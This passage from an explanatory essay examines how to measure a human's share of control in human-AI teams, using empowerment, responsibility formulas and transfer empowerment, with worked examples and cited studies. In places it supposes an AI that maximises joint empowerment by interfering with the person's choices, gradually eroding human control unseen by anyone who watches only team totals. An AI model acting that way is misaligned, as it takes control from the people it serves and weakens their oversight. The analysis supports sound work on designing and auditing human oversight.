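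One could make the capacities add up by applying the Shapley value to them directly. The human would then get the average of two quantities, the human's own empowerment and the amount by which joint empowerment exceeds the AI's. But this gives the members credit for coordination that may never take place. If each member flips one of a light's two switches at random, each would get half a bit of credit for the light, although neither can control it.

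Engineers have had related difficulties dividing the capacity of a radio channel among its users. *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks* (2009) describes an analysis that values a group of users by the highest total rate it can achieve. The Shapley value could give some of those users less than they could get by breaking away, and one of the requirements behind it did not fit the problem. *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory* (2009) finds that the division problem has a much nicer structure in the standard version of such a channel than in one that varies arbitrarily. What a group can achieve depends on the assumptions made about everyone outside it, and the same is true of a human working with an AI.

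### One person with three assistants

Suppose a person can set the lighting in a room to one of four levels and uses all four equally often. The outcome is everything that happens in the room. The person has 2 bits of empowerment and a 100% share, because they are acting alone.

(a) An AI now picks one of 16 playlists and doesn't change the lighting. The room can now be in 4 × 16 = 64 states, so joint empowerment is 6 bits. The person still has 2 bits. Because the lighting and the music don't affect each other, all three definitions give the same human share, 2/6 or 33%.

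(b) Another AI repairs the dimmer so that the person can choose among eight levels, while the AI chooses among 32 playlists. Joint empowerment is 8 bits, and the person's share is 3 bits, or 37.5%.

(c) A third AI plays the 16 playlists but also picks a lighting level at random each time, independently of the person. A coin flip that neither controls then decides whose level takes effect.

In (c), human empowerment is 0.45 bits. The lighting ends up at the person's chosen level about 5/8 of the time, which is half the time because the person's choice sets it and another eighth because the AI sets it and happens to pick the same level. Each of the other three levels comes up about 1/8 of the time. Someone who knows the person's choice therefore has 1.55 bits of uncertainty about the lighting, compared with 2 bits for someone who doesn't, and human empowerment is the difference between the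 two.

Joint empowerment is still 6 bits, because a single agent controlling both members would have the AI always pick the same level as the person, and the coin would make no difference. With this AI, the two choices differ three quarters of the time, and the coin then leaves one bit of uncertainty even for someone who knows both choices. The joint information at the behaviour in use is therefore 6 − 0.75 = 5.25 bits.

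Knowing the AI's choice reduces the uncertainty about the lighting to 1.55 bits, and knowing the person's choice as well reduces it to 0.75 bits. The person's conditional contribution is therefore 1.55 − 0.75 = 0.80 bits. Averaging this with the person's own contribution of 0.45 bits gives 0.625 bits, or 12% of the joint information.

| | Joint empowerment | Human empowerment | Joint information in use | Human's averaged part | Averaged human share |
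|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| (a) AI adds music | 6 bits | 2 bits | 6 bits | 2 bits | 33% |
| (b) AI adds music and repairs the dimmer | 8 bits | 3 bits | 8 bits | 3 bits | 37.5% |
| (c) AI adds music and interferes with the lighting | 6 bits | 0.45 bits | 5.25 bits | 0.625 bits | 12% |

In all three teams, the team's total empowerment rises and the human's share falls. But the human keeps the same control in (a), gains some in (b) and loses most of it in (c). Since the share falls in every case, anyone who reports it should also report the human's empowerment in bits. Those who report the bits should also report the share, because a human can have 2 bits of empowerment whether or not an AI decides everything else.

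A rising share can be just as misleading. If the dimmer in (a) lost two of its four levels and the AI lost 14 of its 16 playlists, the person would have 1 of the team's 2 bits. Their share would rise from 33% to 50% even though their control had halved.

Shares also depend on which outcomes one counts. If only the lighting counts, the joint information in (c) is 1.25 bits, and the person's averaged part is still 0.625 bits. The person's share is then 50% instead of 12%, as expected, since the coin treats the person and the AI alike. In (a), leaving out the music raises the person's share from 33% to 100%. A low share may therefore reflect the AI's influence over outcomes nobody cares about, such as the order of items in a log file.

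The boundary between the AI and its surroundings matters less in this example. If the AI tossed the coin itself, so that the outcome counted as one of its actions, the joint information in (c) would be 6 bits and the person's averaged part 0.73 bits, which is again a 12% share.

### What a floor on human empowerment would add

Joint empowerment doesn't distinguish between outcomes the human selects and outcomes the AI selects. An AI that maximised it would be indifferent between (a) and (c), because both have 6 bits. If (c) had a seventeenth playlist, its joint empowerment would rise to log₂ 68, or 6.09 bits, and the AI would prefer (c). The team would gain 0.09 bits and the person would lose 1.55.

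Nor would joint empowerment reveal a gradual loss. Suppose the AI's choice of lighting replaces the person's with probability q:

| How often the AI's choice replaces the person's | Human empowerment | Joint empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 bits | 6 bits |
| 10% | 1.50 bits | 6 bits |
| 25% | 1.01 bits | 6 bits |
| 50% | 0.45 bits | 6 bits |
| 75% | 0.12 bits | 6 bits |
| Always | 0 bits | 6 bits |

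The first 10% reduces the person's empowerment by a quarter, because an observer can no longer reliably tell from the lighting what the person chose. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite concerns that human control could erode through many transfers that each seem unremarkable. Each row of this table could be one such transfer, and someone who monitored only the team's total would see no change.

An AI can reduce the human's share of empowerment without seeking control. If it acts faster or more precisely than a person, it may increase what the team can do by taking over the controls. The lunar lander copilot, for example, steadied the craft but left pilots with less command of the side thrusters.

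Adding human empowerment to the objective as a separate term, much as AvE adds it to a task reward, would not reliably protect it, because the AI could still trade it for joint empowerment. If an AI maximised the sum of human and joint empowerment, (a) would score 2 + 6 = 8 bits. A version of (c) with 47 playlists would score slightly more, so the AI would again interfere with the lighting. Giving the human's term a larger weight would only raise the number of playlists needed for (c) to score higher.

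A floor rules out such trades. The AI would maximise joint empowerment, or a task reward, only among policies that keep human empowerment at or above a chosen level:

maximise E_joint subject to E_human ≥ E_min.

If E_min is set to the 2 bits that the person has alone, the AI could behave as in (a) or (b) but not as in (c), however much music it offered. The floor has to be in bits because a minimum share of 35% would forbid (a), which takes nothing away from the person, but would allow the team in which the person and the AI have 1 bit each.

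A floor at the unaided level does not limit how large the AI's part may become. If the AI in (a) chose among about a million playlists, joint empowerment would be 22 bits and the human share 9%. The person could still set the lighting as before. Whether they have lost anything depends on whether the AI's 20 bits cover choices they would otherwise have made, and neither the number of bits nor the share measures this.

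A floor in bits can also be met by choices that don't matter to people. In the example with the seven useless switches, the AI could have locked the doors without violating a floor of 2 bits. To prevent this, a designer would have to restrict which outcomes count or set the floor on something closer to people's goals, such as individual power. A floor on effective empowerment wouldn't suit predictable people, who can fall below it even when nothing limits their choices.

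### Other agents' actions as noise

These quantities are hard to calculate when actions and states are continuous and the agents' movements affect each other. In April 2026, Shah and colleagues published a method for this case. It is based on the interference channel, a model from communications engineering in which several senders transmit at once, each to its own receiver. In the method, each agent is a sender, its receiver is its own future state, and the other agents' actions are treated as noise.

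The simplest version has one position that depends on the human's push, the AI's push and some random disturbance. If P_H and P_R are the average squared sizes of the two pushes and N is the variance of the disturbance, the human's empowerment is

E_H = ½ log₂(1 + P_H / (N + P_R)).

With P_H = 15 and N = 1, a person acting alone has 2 bits of empowerment. An AI that adds unrelated pushes with P_R = 4 reduces this to 1 bit. For an observer who knows the AI's pushes and can subtract them, the person's pushes still carry 2 bits. The interference method therefore corresponds to the person's own contribution.

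With the same numbers, the two pushes together carry ½ log₂ 20, or 2.16 bits. This is slightly more than the 2 bits the person's push carried alone, even though the person's own contribution has halved. If the AI instead always pushed in proportion to the person's push, the pair could carry 2.57 bits. That is the joint empowerment under these limits on effort, and two members who act independently can't reach it.

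In the full method, each agent can take many possible actions over time. Shah and colleagues first calculate how the system would change if no agent acted, then how a small push by each agent would change its own future state and everyone else's. From this they calculate the noise each agent faces. An algorithm called water-filling then distributes each agent's limited effort over the kinds of action whose effects stand out most from that noise. Because each agent's effort is noise for the others, the method repeats the calculation until the distributions settle.

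Shah and colleagues tried this on two simulated pendulums whose tips are joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent can apply a torque to its own pendulum, and only that pendulum's angle counts towards its empowerment. When both agents maximised their own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger agent tended to swing its pendulum upright and keep it there, holding the weaker one back through the tendon. When they were about equally strong, both could get their pendulums upright, but each usually had less empowerment than a single dominant agent.

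When one agent maximised the other's empowerment instead of its own, the agent receiving help reached the upright position over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it could not have done so alone. A stronger helper widened this range further. Making one agent stronger therefore reduced the other's control when the stronger agent maximised its own empowerment, but increased it when the stronger agent was helping.

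A similar contrast appears in simulated flocks. In a flock of 125 agents that aligned with their neighbours, average empowerment fell as they all took on the same heading. When each agent instead maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. In a flock of 100, one leader's empowerment rose when all the other agents maximised it. The leader moved against the rest, while the others lined up with one another and gave up their own freedom of direction.

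We can learn little about shares from this method, however. Shah and colleagues contrast their model with the multiple-access channel, in which several senders share one receiver. They use separate receivers because each agent cares only about its own future. They don't calculate joint empowerment, and their model has no common outcome to divide. The method also keeps only the linear response to small actions, which treats the agents' effects as if they added up. It can therefore miss effects that depend on a combination of actions, as with the two switches on the staircase.

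### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured both the joint empowerment and the human empowerment of a real human-AI team. The claim that a team's total can rise while the human's share falls therefore comes from the definitions. They prove that this is possible, but they don't show how often it happens or how large the loss tends to be.

The closest measurement so far is in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026). The study analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. On average, working with the weaker model raised people's chance of a correct answer by 16 percentage points, and working with the stronger one raised it by 24.

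Of these people, 343 answered questions alone and then answered the same questions again with the AI's help, giving 3,038 trials. Riedl and Weidmann used these trials to split the information that two sources gave about whether the final answer was correct. The sources were whether the person's first answer was correct and whether the AI could usually solve the question by itself. They found a synergistic part that was clearly above zero and some information unique to the human, but none unique to the AI. They attribute the last result to their crude measure of the AI's contribution, which ignores what it wrote in the conversation.

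These figures concern correctness, which differs from control. On a question with four options, a person's choice of answer can carry 2 bits, but whether the answer is correct can carry at most 1. A person's first and final answers may also both be correct just because the question is easy, so they can share information even if the first didn't influence the second. People also chose the final answer themselves, so if that choice counts as the human's action, it completely determines the submitted answer, whatever the AI said. If only their first answer counts, the shared information measures how much of their initial judgement remained after the conversation.

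## Human shares measured in aided decisions

Researchers have measured the human's share in a simpler kind of team, in which an automated aid recommends an option and a person makes the final choice. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a formula for this share, which they call the human's causal responsibility. The term means how much the person contributes to what happens, not whether they deserve blame. Their main example is a weapon system that classifies possible targets for an operator, who decides whether to engage them.

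### What the automation leaves open

Let Z be the action the team finally takes, and let Y be everything the automation did beforehand, including its measurements, its analysis and its recommendation. The human's share is

share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

The share is the fraction of the uncertainty about the action that remains after we know Y. It is 0% if Y always predicts the action exactly and 100% if Y doesn't help predict it at all.

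This equals the conditional human share if the human's choice A_H and Y together determine the action, so that H(Z | A_H, Y) = 0. In that case,

I(A_H; Z | Y) = H(Z | Y) − H(Z | A_H, Y) = H(Z | Y)

I(A_H, Y; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | A_H, Y) = H(Z),

and dividing the first line by the second gives the formula. Douer and Meyer accordingly assume that there is no noise inside the system. If the weapon sometimes jammed at random, the formula would credit the operator with the jams.

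If an aid recommends each of two actions half the time, someone who always follows it has a share of 0. Someone who departs from it at random in 10% of cases has a share of 47%, because knowing the recommendation still leaves 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about their action.

A person who always follows the aid has 1 bit of human empowerment, because they could refuse each time. But the formula measures only the control that people use. It must also be the conditional version, because someone who chooses the final action always has an own share of 100%, even if they copy every recommendation.

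### Random errors count as contributions

A person who departs from the aid's recommendation at random in 10% of cases has a share of 47%, which is high for someone who adds only noise. Suppose the aid is right 90% of the time, whichever action it recommends. An expert who overrules it exactly when it is wrong also departs from it in 10% of cases, and so has the same share. The expert raises the team's accuracy from 90% to 100%, while the person who departs at random lowers it to 82%. Someone who ignores the aid and tosses a coin has a share of 100%.

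Douer and Meyer answer this objection mostly implicitly, by calculating the share for a perfectly rational person, who knows how accurate the aid is and combines its advice optimally with their own evidence. Such a person never departs from the advice at random, so a high share means that they have something useful to add. The objection still applies when the formula is used on the behaviour of real people, but one can then compare their share with the rational person's. Where the correct answer T is available, one could also measure I(Z; T | Y), the information that the final action adds about T. This is 0.47 bits for the expert and 0 for the person who departs at random.

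The formula can also give people too little credit. If a doctor diagnoses every scan without looking at the aid's diagnosis, the aid has no influence, yet the doctor's share is 0 whenever the two always agree. Such agreement is likely when both rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) measures this overlap in evidence as the fraction of the AI's cues that the human already has. Douer and Meyer assume in their calculations that the human and the aid observe unrelated properties of each case, such as its visual appearance and its electromagnetic signature. Even then, the two will often agree because both are often right.

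Distinguishing agreement from influence requires knowing what the person would have done alone. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) consider an AI that decides when it is confident and otherwise passes the case to a human, and they ask whether a human working alone would have made the same mistake. If the AI passed the human a case that a human would have got wrong anyway, they hold the human responsible. If the AI didn't ask for help, they hold the AI and whoever designed the rule for asking responsible. They object to methods that assign more blame to whoever contributed more.

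### Experiments with an imperfect aid

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer compared the rational share with the share measured from people's behaviour and the share people felt they had. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors. Items appeared as rectangles, and the 40% that were defective tended to be taller. An aid showed a red light for items it classified as defective and a green light for the rest. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

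For half the students, the heights overlapped so much that a sensible cutoff would classify only about 69% of items correctly by eye, compared with about 87% for the other half. Every student judged 100 items with each of two aids, one about 69% accurate and the other about 87%. The first 50 were mainly for practice.

| Student's accuracy by eye | Aid's accuracy | Rational share | Measured share | Felt share (1 to 7) |
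|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | High | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Students' share was smaller when the aid was more accurate and larger when they were more accurate themselves, as the model predicts. The measured share differed most from the predicted one when less accurate students had the accurate aid. A rational person would overrule the aid in fewer than 2 cases in 100, but judging by their cutoffs, these students did so in about 10. As a result, they distinguished good items from defective ones less well than the aid did alone, and would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. Much of their 46% share therefore consisted of mistakes. Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability compared with the aid's.

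The measured shares are also hard to read as percentages of control. An accurate student who never looked at the accurate aid would have had a share of about 77%, not 100%, because their answers would often have matched anyway.

A second experiment gave 30 less accurate students two accurate aids. The first was set to weigh missed defects against false alarms as the students' payoffs did. The second was set to miss almost no defects, so it also flagged 65% of the good items. The students' rational share of the decision was 12% with the first aid and 73% with the second, and their measured shares were 43% and 85%. They took on more of the decision when the aid's setting didn't match their payoffs, even though both aids were equally good at telling defective items from good ones.

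Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the rational and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98, but the measured share was higher in five of the six.

The felt share is the average of three answers, for example about whether people relied more on the aid than on their own ability. It followed the measured share closely, and Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their contribution quite accurately. But they normalised both measures before comparing them, which can hide a general tendency to over- or underestimate. If we convert the 1 to 7 scale linearly to 0 to 100%, the felt share is lower than the measured one in all six conditions. For less accurate students with the accurate aid, for example, it is 25% instead of 46%. However, people may not use the scale this way. Their answers also depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on how much they had contributed.

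### In the loop with little to add

Militaries often promise to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each use of force. Douer and Meyer argue from their weapon example that this does not ensure meaningful control. The operator in the example always has the final word. But if the automation's sensitivity, the standard measure of how well it distinguishes targets from other objects, is more than twice the operator's, a rational operator's share is below 20%. At three times the operator's sensitivity, the share is close to 0. The result is the same whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless the operator stops it, because the model ignores time pressure and the available information is the same in both cases.

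The same can happen with an AI agent that asks for permission. Suppose it proposes one of 1,024 equally likely commands, and a person approves 99% of proposals regardless of the command. The outcome, either the command or nothing, has an entropy of 9.98 bits. Only 0.08 bits remain once we know the proposal, so the person's share is 0.8%. If the person approved half the proposals instead, their share would be 17%. These figures don't measure how much harm a refusal prevents.

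*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the formula to a dairy in Israel. When a sensor indicates that a milk tank is empty, an operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About one alert in 4,000 is false, and flushing a tank that still contains milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. Checking an empty tank costs 750 shekels in lost production. Even when the operator believes there is milk left, the tank is empty 99.8% of the time, so the expected cost is about 11 shekels for flushing and 748 for checking. A rational operator therefore always flushes the tank, and the human share is 0.

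Five employees then judged a case in which a worker had complied with a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among them considered the worker's responsibility low, while the other four considered it high. The paper acknowledges that five opinions are only anecdotal evidence, but the shift supervisor pointed out that the worker could have called for advice. The formula leaves out this control, which the worker had but didn't use.

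### Judging a single decision

An average over many decisions doesn't settle who was responsible for one accident. For such cases, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, add two measures. One is the human's share of the information behind the decision. It compares three probability estimates: one based on the aid alone (p_aid), one based on the person's own observation alone (p_own), and one that combines them optimally (p_both). With D as a standard distance between probability distributions, the Jensen–Shannon distance, the share is

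D(p_both, p_aid) / [D(p_both, p_aid) + D(p_both, p_own)].

The other measure is how reasonable the chosen action was. It equals exp(U_chosen − U_best), where U is an action's expected payoff given everything the person knew. The best action scores 100%, and much worse ones score close to 0%.

In the paper's example, an aid reports a signal, much like a fraud alert, and a person decides whether to accept the report. The signal is 72% likely given the aid's report alone, 1% likely given the person's own observation alone, and 8% likely given both. The person's share of the information is 79%. They reject the report, but the signal turns out to be real. The decision was still 100% reasonable, because rejecting the report had an expected payoff of 7.6 and accepting it had one of −8.4.

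The second measure partly fixes the problem with random errors, because a careless departure from good advice usually gets a low score. However, it requires reconstructing what the person knew and how much they valued each outcome. The score also depends on the units used for payoffs. In this example, accepting the alert scores almost 0, but dividing all payoffs by ten would raise its score to 20% without changing the situation.

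### Human contributions to text from language models

For language models, the closest counterpart to these measures is a score for how much of a text comes from the person who wrote the prompt. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compares the text's surprisal with and without the prompt. If giving the model the prompt lowers the surprisal from 100 bits to 40, the human contribution is 60%. This resembles the human's own share, because whatever the prompt doesn't explain counts as the AI's contribution. The score agreed with human judgements in 96% of 1,500 comparisons between texts with clearly different scores.

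Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, found an easy way to inflate the human contribution score. They asked models to write news articles from a title and to include eight random codes, such as PX-7A9-A11. With one model, the codes raised the average human contribution from 55% to 75%, although they added nothing to the story. With another, the same articles averaged 85% when the evaluator was given the full prompt and 15% when it was given the prompt without the codes. As with random departures from an aid's advice, people get credit for whatever is hard to predict, even if it is useless. The score also can't be used to tell whether a person wrote the prompt or copied it from another AI.

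Large studies of AI use can avoid computing entropies. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorts 250,000 conversations into five levels of human agency, from tasks the AI handles alone to tasks that need continuous human involvement. These levels are easier to apply to open-ended work, but their definitions mostly describe how much the AI depends on human help, which can differ from how much the human decides.

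### When the AI changes

Douer and Meyer's formula requires the probabilities of what the automation and the human do. Estimating these from past decisions works only if the system is stationary (the probabilities stay the same over time) and ergodic (a long enough record is representative). An update to the AI can violate both assumptions.

Suppose someone overrules an aid at random in 2% of cases before an update and in 20% afterwards. Their share is 14% in the first period and 72% in the second. If the periods are equally long, the average share is 43%, but calculating it from the combined records gives 50%. The error is much larger if an update swaps the meanings of the aid's red and green lights and the person adapts at once. They follow the aid perfectly in both periods, so their share is 0% in each. In the combined records, however, the colour doesn't predict their action, so their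 share appears to be 100%.

Douer and Meyer suggest limiting the calculation to stable periods, or repeating it until the result settles. This takes time after every update. Someone who overrules the aid in 2% of cases has a 13% chance of never overruling it in 100 decisions, which would make their estimated share 0.

An update also makes people's knowledge of the aid outdated. If the accurate aid in the experiment became as inaccurate as the other one, the rational share for less accurate students would rise from 12% to 69%. Students who hadn't noticed the change would keep following the aid's advice too often.

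With language models, even a stable period may not provide the necessary probabilities. The formula must account for everything the automation did, but a model rarely writes the same text twice. If every recommendation in the records is unique, each one appears to determine the action that followed, so simple counting gives a human share of 0. Sorting the texts into a few categories, such as "approve" and "reject", avoids this but discards details that people may have responded to. For example, a person might usually follow an aid's recommendation but always do the opposite when it expresses low confidence, which happens in 10% of cases. The person's measured share is 0 if the records include the aid's confidence, but 47% if they include only its recommendation, the same as for someone who goes against the advice at random equally often.

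## How to tell who directs the team

A person and an AI agent order parts for a workshop, and for every order each of them records a choice between two suppliers. After a year, each supplier has received half of the orders, and the two records match exactly. The person's choice carries 1 bit of information about where an order went, and so does the AI's. Once we know one record, the other adds no information. All three definitions of the human share therefore treat the person and the AI alike.

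Several kinds of team could have produced these records. The AI may obey the person, the person may approve whatever the AI proposes, or both may follow the same price list without paying attention to each other. Knowing who chose first doesn't always help, because an AI that has learned someone's habits can propose the supplier they were about to pick.

To find out who follows whom, we have to change one member's choice and watch the other. We can first use coin tosses to choose the AI's proposals for ten orders. If the person confirms all ten, they are almost certainly following the AI, because someone who ignored the proposals would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching them all. We can then use coin tosses to make the person's choices for another ten orders. An obedient AI will match every one. If neither member follows the other's random choices, something else, such as the price list,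 explains why they had always agreed.

### Influence from one member to the other

Transfer empowerment is the largest amount of information that one agent's actions can carry to another agent's later actions or sensor readings. With actions at the receiving end, the two directions are

T(human→AI) = max I(A_H; A_R′)

T(AI→human) = max I(A_R; A_H′),

where the prime marks the other member's next action. The maximum runs over all the ways in which the sender could choose, and the receiver's policy stays fixed.

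In the workshop, if the AI always obeys, the human has 1 bit of transfer empowerment over the AI, and the AI has none over the human. If the human approves everything the AI proposes, the two values are reversed. If both follow the price list, both values are 0. If the human departs from the AI's proposal at random in one order out of ten, the AI has 0.53 bits over the human.

Measuring influence on a teammate's sensor readings is broader than measuring influence on its actions. For example, someone who steps in front of a robot changes what its camera records, even if the robot carries on as planned.

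### A game companion that stays close

*Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) describes an AI-controlled companion for a simple dungeon game, in which a human player walks through rooms and fights enemies. The companion maximises a weighted sum of the player's empowerment (weight 0.5), transfer from the companion to the player's sensors (0.3), and the companion's own empowerment (0.2).

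The transfer term keeps the companion near the player. If the companion maximized only its own empowerment, it would stay in the middle of a room, because a narrow corridor leaves it few places to go. With a transfer weight of at least 0.3, it followed the player through the corridor. It also preferred squares diagonally next to the player, where it didn't block the way.

Transfer from the companion to the player rewards the companion for being able to affect the player, and getting in the player's way can count for as much as helping, so the player's empowerment needs more weight. Because the companion also valued its own empowerment and treated all of the player's actions as equally likely, it tended to avoid places where the player could shoot it. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this by making the companion ignore player actions that would probably kill it.

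The evidence is qualitative. Guckelsberger and colleagues describe what the companion did in a few scenarios. They leave to future work how human players would experience it, including how much agency they would feel.

### A robot that responds to people

A year later, Salge and Polani considered the opposite direction, from human to robot. They wanted to replace Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people, require it to obey them and require it to protect itself. Robots at the time had no reliable way to apply a word like "harm", so Salge and Polani proposed three quantities that a robot could calculate. Human empowerment replaces the ban on harm, transfer from human to robot replaces obedience, and the robot's own empowerment replaces self-protection, though the match is deliberately loose. They suspect that a robot maximising human empowerment over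 a long enough horizon would not need the other two terms, because it would have to stay intact and responsive to be useful.

In a simulation of a robot that shuts down near people, transfer empowerment from human to robot is slightly higher in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance, where a step by the person decides whether the robot can move. The robot's own empowerment is lower in the same ring.

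In another simulation, the robot moves in the same direction as the person whenever it can see them. Transfer is highest where the robot has a clear view of the person but is far enough away to avoid shutting down. Here the person influences the robot through the robot's own decisions, so the robot can increase that influence by responding more reliably. Transfer would be just as high if the robot always moved in the opposite direction, and the person could still learn to steer it.

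Salge and Polani prefer to maximise transfer from the human to the robot because a robot can adjust its own responses, while people shouldn't have to adjust theirs to suit a robot. If the robot maximised transfer in the other direction, it could gain by taking control away from the human, and it would score highly with a person who approved every proposal. Salge and Polani argue that control over a shared variable is limited, so if one agent has full control, the other has none. This is true of control being exercised, but with the two staircase switches, either member could fully control the light as long as the other left their switch alone.

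Two features of these simulations limit what we can learn from them about who directs the team. First, each agent senses only its own position. If both could sense everything, transfer from human to robot would equal human empowerment, so measuring it separately would add no information. Second, the calculation uses the 2005 definition of empowerment, which doesn't account for a person who watches the robot and adjusts halfway through.

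### A listener that pays attention

Agents that train together can learn to rely on what their partners usually do instead of watching what they are doing now. To prevent this, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, added transfer empowerment to the agents' reward. They defined it as how much one agent's action can affect the other's next action. This excludes changes to an agent's surroundings that the agent doesn't react to, so the measure is better suited to showing who follows whom.

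In the main test of transfer empowerment, a speaker sends symbols to a listener, who must work out which landmark to go to. With three landmarks and three symbols, the listener reached the target in 91.1% of episodes, about as often as with a standard training method (92.0%). In a harder version with six landmarks, five symbols and obstacles that only the speaker could see, the listener succeeded in 61.1% of episodes with transfer empowerment and 40.5% without it.

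A third method rewarded the mutual information between the actions the agents actually took, and the listener succeeded in only 31.5% of the harder episodes. This reward is high only if both agents keep varying their actions, which can make it harder to stick to a good strategy once they have found one. Transfer empowerment depends on whether the listener would react if the message changed, so the speaker doesn't have to keep changing it.

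Van der Heiden and colleagues also tried joint empowerment as a substitute that takes less computation, because the number of pairs of agents grows quickly with team size. When three agents had to spread out over three landmarks, they succeeded in 95.9% of episodes with joint empowerment, 89.9% with transfer empowerment and 80.5% with standard training. Joint empowerment can therefore help a team coordinate, but it treats the team as a single agent, so it can't identify a leader. All the agents were programs, and van der Heiden and colleagues leave cooperation with humans for later research.

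High transfer in both directions doesn't guarantee that a team achieves anything. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, imagines two agents that take turns sending messages and always reply predictably. With 1,024 possible messages, each agent can have 10 bits of influence over what it hears back, even if the messages are arbitrary and nothing else happens.

### Plasticity

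Abel and colleagues look at influence from the receiving end. They define an agent's plasticity as the directed information from its observations to its actions, maximised over a set of environments:

plasticity = max I(O₁, …, Oₙ → A₁, …, Aₙ).

An agent that always does the same thing, or whose actions depend only on its own earlier actions, has a plasticity of 0.

"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. This is because an agent turns the history so far into an action and an environment turns it into an observation, so swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns one into the other. If Alice and Bob play poker and each observes only the other's actions, Bob's plasticity is Alice's empowerment. With more chips, Alice can place a wider range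 of bets, which gives Bob more to react to.

The same holds for a person and an AI if each observes only what the other does. The AI's plasticity, maximised over everything the person might do, is then the person's transfer empowerment over the AI. In practice the AI also observes the rest of the world, so it can be very plastic without responding to the person at all, for example by buying from whichever supplier is cheaper.

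Plasticity also depends on the set of environments used to measure it. Abel and colleagues prove that it is always 0 in a single environment without chance. If a person always picks the same supplier, an obedient AI has no changes to react to, so its plasticity is 0, the same as that of an AI that ignores people. Adding environments to the set never lowers plasticity and can raise it. If the set also includes someone who chooses between the suppliers at random, the obedient AI's plasticity rises above 0, while the other AI's stays at 0. Abel and colleagues connect this to interventions, in which an experimenter changes the environment and watches how the agent responds.

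They also prove that there is a trade-off between plasticity and empowerment over any given stretch of time. If a person and an AI each have two options per turn, their influence on each other totals at most 1 bit per turn. If the person's influence on the AI reaches that limit, the AI can't influence the person during that stretch, although the roles may change later.

This limit applies to a fixed pair of policies. Transfer empowerment maximises each direction separately, so the two values can add up to more than the limit. Suppose two partners each copy the other's last choice. Each has 1 bit of transfer empowerment over the other. But if they start with the same choice and nobody intervenes, they repeat it forever, and you can't detect influence in either direction from their records.

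### Effects on a teammate's certainty

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, August 2025) proposes a way to measure how each agent affects its teammates' decisions, even when they all act at once. The method applies the agents' chosen actions one at a time, usually in random order. After each action, it compares how the remaining agents would now choose with how they would have chosen before. Averaging the results over different orders, as the Shapley value does, gives each agent's effect on the others.

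The main measure is how one agent's move affects a teammate's certainty, which is the logarithm of the number of available actions minus the entropy of the teammate's policy. A teammate who is equally likely to take any of four actions has a certainty of 0 bits. If another agent's move makes them choose one action 90% of the time and split the rest evenly among the other three, their certainty rises to 1.37 bits. A separate score measures how similarly two agents would act in the same position.

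Selmonaj and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents in three games. In a foraging game, all agents must surround the same apple before they can pick it up. When one agent moved to a square below an apple, its teammates became more certain about where to go, and their expected reward rose. Over 500 episodes, the teammates' certainty and expected reward tended to rise together.

In a game of tag, players' certainty about what to do and their expected reward often moved in opposite directions. As predators approached, prey became more certain, but their expected reward fell. Predators raised their teammates' expected reward while making them less certain. In simulated football, teammates made the player with the ball more decisive just before a goal, but the average effect over 50 episodes was negligible.

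A change in certainty is therefore a poor measure of help, and it can also miss influence. If a warning makes someone who was sure to turn left equally sure to turn right, it determines their decision without changing their certainty. Selmonaj and colleagues equate the gain in certainty with mutual information, but this can't hold in general, because the gain is sometimes negative and mutual information never is. The method also requires the exact probabilities of a teammate's actions, which a program can supply but a person can't. In a human-AI team, it is therefore easier to measure the human's effect on the AI than the AI's effect on the human.

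### Four destinations and 1,024 routes

A person can direct one part of a task while an AI directs another. Suppose a passenger tells a driverless car which of 4 places to go, and the AI picks one of 1,024 routes there. If all combinations are equally likely, the whole trip carries log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits, of which the passenger contributes 2 and the AI 10. All three definitions give the same human share because the choices are independent and both can be inferred from the trip.

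| Outcome | Total | Human's part | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination and route | 12 bits | 2 bits | 17% |
| Destination, route and one of 1,024 patterns of lane changes | 22 bits | 2 bits | 9% |
| Destination | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Whether the trip uses a toll road (half the routes to each place do) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0% |

The passenger and the car behave the same way in the first, third and fourth rows, and only the outcome differs. In the second row, the share falls because the description of the trip includes details that few passengers care about. A passenger going to the airport would probably say that they direct the trip because they chose where it ends, but one who wants a scenic drive might disagree. Anyone making a claim about who directs a team therefore has to state which outcome they mean.

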